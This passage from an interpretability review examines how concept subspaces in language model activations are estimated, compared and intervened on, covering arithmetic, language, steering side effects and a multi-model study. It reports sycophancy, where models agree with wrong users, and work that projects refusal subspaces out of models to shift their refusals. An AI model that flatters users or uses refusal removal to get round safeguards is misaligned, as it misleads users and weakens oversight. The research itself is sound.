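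The reverse test would not have revealed this. A single gender direction holds too little information to identify 28 professions, and removing it barely affected profession accuracy, whether it came from the probe or LEACE. Purity and interference therefore need to be measured for both concepts.

For some concepts, one label determines another exactly. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied multiplication problems such as 23 × 17, where the product of the units digits, 21, determines the last digit of the answer, 1. Each last-digit mean is a weighted average of units-product means, so a class-means subspace for the last digit must lie inside one for the units product. A correct estimator can therefore find a subspace for the last digit that the model may use only for the units product.

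### When low overlap is not an error

Two correct estimates of a concept's subspace can have low overlap if the layer stores the concept more than once. In the earlier example of a layer that stores the day of the week twice, two estimators could each return a different copy, giving an overlap score of 0.

An extreme case is BERT fine-tuned to predict profession. Naowarat and colleagues found that profession could be predicted from random 28-dimensional subspaces with 84.1 percent accuracy, the same as from the whole space. In standard 768-dimensional BERT, two such subspaces have an expected overlap of only 28/768, or about 0.04.

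Leakage helps distinguish redundancy from error. If estimate A has high leakage, the model also encodes the concept outside A, so a second estimate B can have high retention while being orthogonal to A. If removing A leaves no linear information about the concept, any B orthogonal to A has none either. Even then, the overlap between two estimates can be small but nonzero, like the 0.04 between LDA and class means.

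Comparing the readings is a useful second check. In that example, the LDA and class-mean readings have a within-class correlation of 0.71, although the directions are 79 degrees apart. Studies that compare two concepts, layers or models should use the same estimator throughout, because otherwise a difference between estimators can look like a difference between representations.

Two subspaces can perform similarly without coinciding. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) estimated language subspaces in four models from mathematics problems translated into 11 languages. One estimator used the mean activation for each language. The other subtracted each problem's average activation across languages, scaled the remainders to equal length, and took their principal components. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the two ten-dimensional subspaces captured 43 and 48 percent of the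 squared length of the differences between translations.

Across layers, the shares for the two estimators were almost perfectly correlated (at least 0.988). But two orthogonal subspaces could each capture 45 percent, so testing whether the directions agree would require principal angles. Components of ordinary activations, found without language labels, also captured a substantial share, which suggests that much of the agreement comes from high-variance directions.

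When Punglia and colleagues removed either subspace from the activations for a different set of mathematics problems, a newly trained classifier still identified the language at least 99.7 percent of the time. If they had removed the new problems' own language means, a linear classifier would have had nothing to use, so the language means must differ between the two sets. LEACE failed to generalise to new speakers in the same way.

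### Recovering concepts with many classes

*Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* (ICML 2026) proposes representing concepts with many classes as affine subspaces, which are subspaces offset from the origin. Steering a model with points sampled from such a subspace gives more varied outputs about the concept than steering along a single direction.

The MAxBench benchmark of Appapogu and colleagues compares ten ways of recovering such concepts. Five of them produce affine subspaces centred on the concept's average activation. Averaged over six concepts in Gemma-3-1B, their scores were almost equal on the scale from 0 to 2:

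| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Differences between class means | 1.59 |
| Factor analysis | 1.58 |
| Principal components | 1.58 |
| Probe with a penalty that favours few dimensions | 1.56 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 |
| Mixture of local subspaces | 1.40 |
| Single mean-difference direction | 1.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 0.99 |

The standard deviations for the first five methods are 0.11 to 0.13, larger than the gaps between their scores. These scores don't show that the five methods found the same subspace, because all five share an offset and the benchmark doesn't measure angles. The sparse autoencoder latents had an offset of zero, so their low score reflects the missing offset as well as the choice of directions.

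The five methods differed in how well they generalised. Appapogu and colleagues left some members of each concept out of the estimation and counted how many new members appeared in the steered text. For vehicles, factor analysis produced 76 new members and principal components only 37, although their overall scores were equal.

A curve can do better than a subspace when the classes have an order. For days of the week, a smooth curve through all seven means scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, against 1.84 for the best affine subspace. The curve was slightly ahead on Qwen-3.5-4B (1.73 against 1.72) and behind on Llama-3.1-8B (1.71 against 1.81). On the larger models, asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher than every method when averaged over all six concepts.

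*From Directions to Regions* (2026) introduced the mixture of local subspaces, which divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and directions of variation, without using concept labels. The paper reports that this method often steers better than sparse autoencoders, and the MAxBench scores for Gemma-3-1B are consistent with this. But the method is less reliable than the affine methods. On days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.32, while all five affine methods scored at least 1.75.

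### A distribution of probe vectors

In an earlier proposal, *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) addressed how probes for one concept vary with their training data. For each of 16 concepts, such as birds, they generated 5,000 texts with the concept and 5,000 without it, then trained 1,000 probes, each on a random 1,000 texts of either kind. The cosines between probes for the same concept ranged from about 0.8 to 0.9 in the second-to-last layer of three language models.

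They then fitted a normal distribution to the 1,000 weight vectors, treating every coordinate as independent, and sampled new vectors from it. They call this distribution a Gaussian concept subspace. Vectors sampled near its centre had cosine similarities above 0.93 with one another and usually classified texts at least as well as the trained probes did.

The spread of these probes is weak evidence that the concept has several dimensions, because noisy estimates of a single direction could also produce it. If the noise is independent and typical cosines within the two groups are 0.85 and 0.95, the cosine between a trained and a sampled vector should be roughly √(0.85 × 0.95) = 0.90. Zhao and colleagues report 0.88 to 0.93. Larger training sets would reduce this noise but would not remove a real second dimension.

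The distribution also varies along every coordinate, so it does not define a k-dimensional subspace that could be compared using principal angles. It is better understood as describing the uncertainty in one direction. For a concept with several classes, refitting a multinomial estimator on new samples would separate the dimensions that recur from those that come from noise.

### Choosing the number of dimensions

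For methods based on class means, k must be smaller than the number of classes, so the eleven languages in Punglia and colleagues' study allow at most ten dimensions. Their second estimator uses single problems instead of means and has no such limit. In the Qwen2.5-7B layer discussed above, the share of the translation differences that it captured rose from 48 percent with ten dimensions to 57 percent with 20 and 74 percent with 100, so these figures are no evidence that ten is the natural size.

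A permutation test can remove dimensions that are only noise. Kumar and colleagues decomposed the class means for 108 arithmetic concepts in three models. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times and kept each component whose singular value exceeded the 99th percentile of the corresponding values from the shuffled data. The resulting subspaces had a median of nine dimensions, a mean of 18.3 and a maximum of 199. Many of the concepts were digits, whose ten means span at most nine dimensions.

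This test finds the dimensions that are statistically distinguishable from chance, however small they are. With more texts, smaller differences between means pass the test, so k can grow even though the model has not changed.

Another common rule is to keep enough components to reach a set share of the variance. Cho and colleagues chose one or two components for each quantity, which captured more than 90 percent of the variance between its levels in most cases. They kept the same number before and after training so that a change in k could not affect the comparison.

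Retention and leakage can require very different values of k. Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE with 1,172 speakers to estimate speaker subspaces of increasing size in HuBERT's 768-dimensional space:

| Dimensions | Retention (%) | Leakage (%) | Phone error inside (%) | Phone error outside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
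| 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |

The first 100 dimensions give most of the achievable retention, which is 80 percent for the whole space. Reducing leakage to near the guessing level of 2.7 percent takes about 700 dimensions, and a speaker subspace that large contains nearly all the information about phones. A small subspace is enough to identify the speaker, but no subspace size removes the speaker's identity fully without also removing information about phones.

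Steering scores are less useful for choosing k. In MAxBench, the affine methods' scores barely changed between 1 and 16 dimensions, so a high score at k = 16 is not evidence that the concept has 16 dimensions.

Papers should report k for each concept, the rule used to choose it, and whether the estimator subtracted a mean. They should also report the overlap at several values of k, with the chance level for each, because the overlap at a single k may not show where two estimates agree. For example, if two estimators share their first three directions but the next seven from one are orthogonal to the next seven from the other, the overlap is 1 at k = 3 and 0.3 at k = 10.

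## Whether overlap predicts the effect of an intervention

Researchers often measure the overlap between two concept subspaces to predict whether changing one concept will disturb the other. They infer that it will if the subspaces overlap, and that it won't if they are orthogonal. Part of this inference follows from geometry, since projecting concept A's subspace out of an activation leaves the component in concept B's subspace unchanged if the two are orthogonal. But this is guaranteed only at the layer where the projection takes place, and researchers want to predict the effect on the model's output.

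### What the effect depends on

Let f be a number that summarises the output, such as the log-probability of one answer minus that of another. A small change δ to the activation changes f by about gᵀδ, where the gradient g lists how fast f changes along each coordinate.

Suppose B's concept direction is b = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of B's output is g = (0, 1). Adding b raises the output by 0.8. Adding (1, 0) has no effect, although its cosine with b is 0.6. Adding (0.8, −0.6) lowers the output by 0.6, although it is orthogonal to b. The effect depends on the angle between the added vector and g, which need not point along b because g acts as a readout, like a probe. For example, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a direction can control whether Llama-3.1-70B calls a tool without being the direction that best decodes whether it does.

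If we project out A's subspace instead, the activation h changes by −P_A h, and the output changes by about −gᵀP_A h. B's subspace does not appear in this formula. The effect depends on how much of the activation lies in A's subspace and how closely that part aligns with g.

A subspace can also hold variance that the model doesn't use, so g is close to zero there. GPT-2, for example, has a weekday circle but solves few weekday problems. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that changes along many directions don't affect the output of later layers, so very different vectors can have the same effect. Their proof holds only for small changes. In their experiments, two methods of extracting a steering vector produced vectors with cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but classifiers detected little difference between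 the resulting texts. This is good evidence only if each vector changes the text substantially, because classifiers would also detect little difference if both vectors did almost nothing.

When the change is larger, the non-linear steps in later layers also affect the result. Llama models use root-mean-square normalization, so removing a subspace that holds half of an activation's squared length multiplies every remaining component by 1.41, including those orthogonal to the subspace. Their feed-forward layers also multiply pairs of values read from the activation. If one value comes from A and the other from B, setting the value from A to zero also removes B's contribution to the product, whatever the angle between A and B.

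### Refusal and sycophancy in six models

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) tested the inference on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For refusal, it used five categories of request that a model would normally decline, such as copyright violations and deception. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, the categories were geography, history, mathematics, science and subjective opinions.

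For each category, the researchers took the differences between activations for paired prompts that encouraged opposite responses, and used the top two principal components of these differences as the subspace. They then projected one category's subspace out of the activations and measured how the model's preference between the two responses changed on another category's prompts. This preference is a difference in log-probabilities, so an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

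All the refusal categories lead to the same decision, so their subspaces could overlap merely because each contains that decision. To check, Sharma and colleagues pooled the differences from all categories, found the two components most correlated with the model's preference, and removed them before computing the overlap again. The table gives the mean overlap between refusal categories in the last 12 layers:

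| Model | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.30 | 0.33 |

The paper concludes that the shared decision dominates the original overlap, but these averages support that only for Llama.

The interventions often had strong effects on other categories, and the effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing one refusal subspace changed the preference on another category's prompts by 6.71, while the reverse intervention changed it by 0.21. Three pairs of sycophancy categories in the same model show how loosely these effects follow the overlap:

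| Categories | Overlap | Effect of removing the first on the second | Effect of removing the second on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and history | 0.83 | −0.20 | −2.40 |
| Mathematics and science | 0.84 | −3.15 | +0.25 |
| Subjective opinions and geography | 0.24 | −7.55 | +2.31 |

Removing the science subspace barely affected answers about history, despite an overlap of 0.83. Removing the subspace for subjective opinions cut the odds of a sycophantic answer about geography by a factor of about 1,900, even though the overlap was only 0.24. In a test with eight refusal categories from existing datasets, one category's subspace in Gemma-2-9B had an overlap of at most 0.10 with each of the others, yet removing it changed the preference on all seven by 3.7 to 4.0.

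Across all ordered pairs of the original refusal categories in the last 12 layers, the correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was 0.43 for Llama-3-8B, 0.21 for Mistral-7B and 0.16 for Gemma-2-9B. Overlap therefore accounts for at most 18 percent of the variance in these models. Among larger models, the correlation was about 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 for Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B followed a different pattern. Sharma and colleagues conclude that overlap identifies pairs that can interact but does not reliably predict how strongly they do.

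The strong effects at an overlap of 0.10 or less cast doubt on even the first half of that conclusion. However, the study measures overlap after removing the decision-related components, while the interventions remove subspaces that still contain them. Two categories with low measured overlap may therefore share the directions that produce the effect. The correlations are consistent with this. As the researchers increased the number of excluded components from one to four, the correlation between overlap and effect fell from 0.54 to 0.02 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.23 to −0.04 in Mistral-7B.

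Sampling error also weakens the test. When Sharma and colleagues re-estimated each category's subspace from resampled data, the mean overlap between estimates for the same category was 0.69 in Llama-3-8B, 0.40 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.33 in Mistral-7B. Different categories in the same layer of Mistral-7B had a mean overlap of 0.31, almost as high as that between estimates for one category. Sharma and colleagues call the subspaces stable because the same-category overlaps are hundreds of times above chance, but overlaps this noisy could not correlate strongly with the effect of an intervention.

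The effects depend mostly on which subspace the researchers removed. In the layer they report in most detail, the choice of source category accounts for at least 99 percent of the variance in the refusal effects in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which leaves almost no variation specific to a pair of categories for overlap to predict. The measured output is always the same choice between refusing and complying, so the target category affects the result only through its prompts. Projection also removes the component in that subspace that all prompts share, which probably shifts the output by a similar amount for every category.

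Sharma and colleagues explain the differences between sources by their angle to the decision subspace, the span of the decision-related components, with smaller angles expected to produce larger effects. The measured effects often don't follow this pattern. In Gemma-2-9B, the subspace for deceptive requests was 75 degrees from the decision subspace and had an average effect of about 7.5, while the one for harmful requests was 57 degrees away and had an effect of 0.3. In Mistral-7B, the closest category, at 35 degrees, had one of the smallest effects. In several of the larger models, larger angles were even associated with stronger effects, according to the paper's appendix.

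The failure doesn't rule out the idea that an intervention's effect depends on how close the removed subspace is to the directions that determine the output. Components that correlate with the model's preference may not determine it, and the angle ignores how much of the activation lies in the removed subspace. Computing gᵀP_A h would test the idea more directly.

### Steering one behaviour and measuring the others

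Steering studies test the same inference with single directions and a different output for each behaviour. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models on each of seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and measured the effect on the other six. Repeating this at seven depths gave 1,176 measurements. The added vector was always 20 percent as long as a typical activation. The cosine between two behaviours' directions had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect, which fell to 0.04 when the signs were ignored.

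Cosines therefore gave some indication of the sign of a side effect, but almost none of its size. For single directions, the overlap score is the squared cosine, so it discards the cosine's sign, the only informative part here.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured side effects among 67 behaviours in three models, using a second language model to score the texts. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variance in the side effects, and the best of several similarity scores explained 23 percent. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects of opposite sign. A symmetric measure cannot predict both effects in such a pair, because it gives the same score in both directions. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering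 towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues then tried an asymmetric prediction, using only ordinary text. They fitted a linear map W from activations at the steered layer to activations four or five layers later, and trained a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. The predicted effect of adding v is rᵀWv, so Wᵀr estimates the gradient g. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine similarity. Among the side effects predicted to be largest, the predicted sign was correct 68 to 78 percent of the time.

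These correlations are still modest. Side effects measured on separate halves of the data correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.91, so measurement noise is not the main reason. But the improvement over cosine similarity supports the gradient argument, because the method compares a displacement with a readout instead of with another displacement.

The cosine between two directions is sometimes consistent with the side effects of steering. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model towards nervousness also made it more careless, as the positive correlation between the two trait vectors suggested. The side effect was 18 percent as large as the main effect, but this is only one pair of traits. Forcing directions to be orthogonal can also substantially weaken the steering, as *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports for five personality traits.

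### A shared addition mechanism in Llama

Feucht and colleagues' study of cyclic arithmetic offers better evidence of shared use, because its subspaces come from interventions. The tasks were addition and problems about months, weekdays and hours. For each task, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains an orthonormal basis so that copying the coordinates in its span from one prompt to another changes the answer in a chosen way. For example, copying the input month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make Llama-3.1-8B answer December.

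Just before the feed-forward step in layer 18, copying the starting point or the number of steps had the intended effect in 93 to 99 percent of new pairs for the three cyclic tasks. Just after the feed-forward step, copying the result worked in 85 to 98 percent of pairs across all four tasks. The subspaces had 8 to 16 dimensions.

The researchers trained each task's subspaces separately, then computed the mean cosine of the principal angles between tasks at every layer. For the subspaces that hold the result, this mean rose around layers 16 to 20, far above the average for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. That average should be only about 0.05 in a 4,096-dimensional space. Random baselines that ignore the covariance of the data are easy to exceed, especially here, because the search started from directions within the top principal components that hold 90 percent of the variance.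 The rise in particular layers is therefore more informative than the comparison with chance.

Unlike the cosines, the transplants described earlier, in which a month problem made an addition prompt output the sum, show that the addition task can use a value from the month task. The transfer also works in the other direction. For example, inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a month problem should produce February. In layer 18, such transplants gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time in all three cyclic tasks. When the model answered a month problem incorrectly, transplanting its result into an addition prompt still produced the correct sum in 63 percent of cases.

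Transplants can also reveal differences in how two tasks use the same subspace. Transplanting results from weekday problems produced sums that were consistently 4 too high if Monday counts as 1, so the model seems to number Monday as 5. Principal angles would not reveal this difference, because they would be the same under any numbering.

Feucht and colleagues also tested the 28 feed-forward neurons in layer 18 that write most strongly to the addition subspace. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the cyclic problems limited to one full cycle:

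| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only these neurons in that feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 |
| Months | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 |

The same few neurons matter for all four tasks, which is strong evidence of a shared mechanism. The overlap helped locate this mechanism and gave a reason to try the transplants, but overlap alone would not have established that all four tasks use it.

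### Separating shared use from shared location

Geometry alone can support claims about where a model stores two concepts and how removing one changes the other's coordinates in the same layer, but claims about the model's answers require an intervention. In the earlier example, a day and a month are stored in the same plane at different tokens. Their overlap is 1, but changing the activation within that plane at the day's token need not affect the model's answers about the month.

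A test for shared use could work as follows:

1. Estimate both subspaces on one set of prompts, and use the same estimates for the overlap and the interventions.
2. Find the principal vectors. Average each closely aligned pair to get the shared directions, then project these out of both subspaces to get each concept's private directions.
3. On new prompts, replace the activation's component along the shared directions with its value from another prompt. Unlike deletion, this preserves what all prompts have in common. Do the same for each set of private directions.
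4. Measure a separate output for each concept, and compare the effects with those of equally large changes along control directions.

If replacing the shared directions changes both outputs, the model uses them for both concepts. If it changes only A's output, while B's depends on its private directions, the subspaces overlap but the model uses the shared directions only for A. Inserting values from A's prompts into B's prompts then tests whether the model encodes both concepts the same way. The transplants in Llama-3.1-8B did this for the combined span of both tasks' subspaces, so they don't show whether the shared directions alone would be enough.

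Sharma and colleagues ran a partial version of this test, using deletion instead of replacement and measuring only one output. They suggest that shared directions often account for the side effects. But for one pair of categories in Llama-3-8B, removing the shared direction changed the preference by about 0.9, while removing one category's private directions changed it by about 2.7.

Finding no change can also mislead, because the model may hold another copy of the concept elsewhere. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) shows why it helps to remove several sets of directions together. The researchers steered what models said about their attitude to risk and, separately, the risks they took. Removing the self-report directions left 92 to 97 percent of steering's effect on choices, which is good evidence that self-reports and choices use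 largely separate directions. Within self-reports, however, some effects survived the removal of any one other set of directions but largely disappeared when the researchers removed all the others at once.
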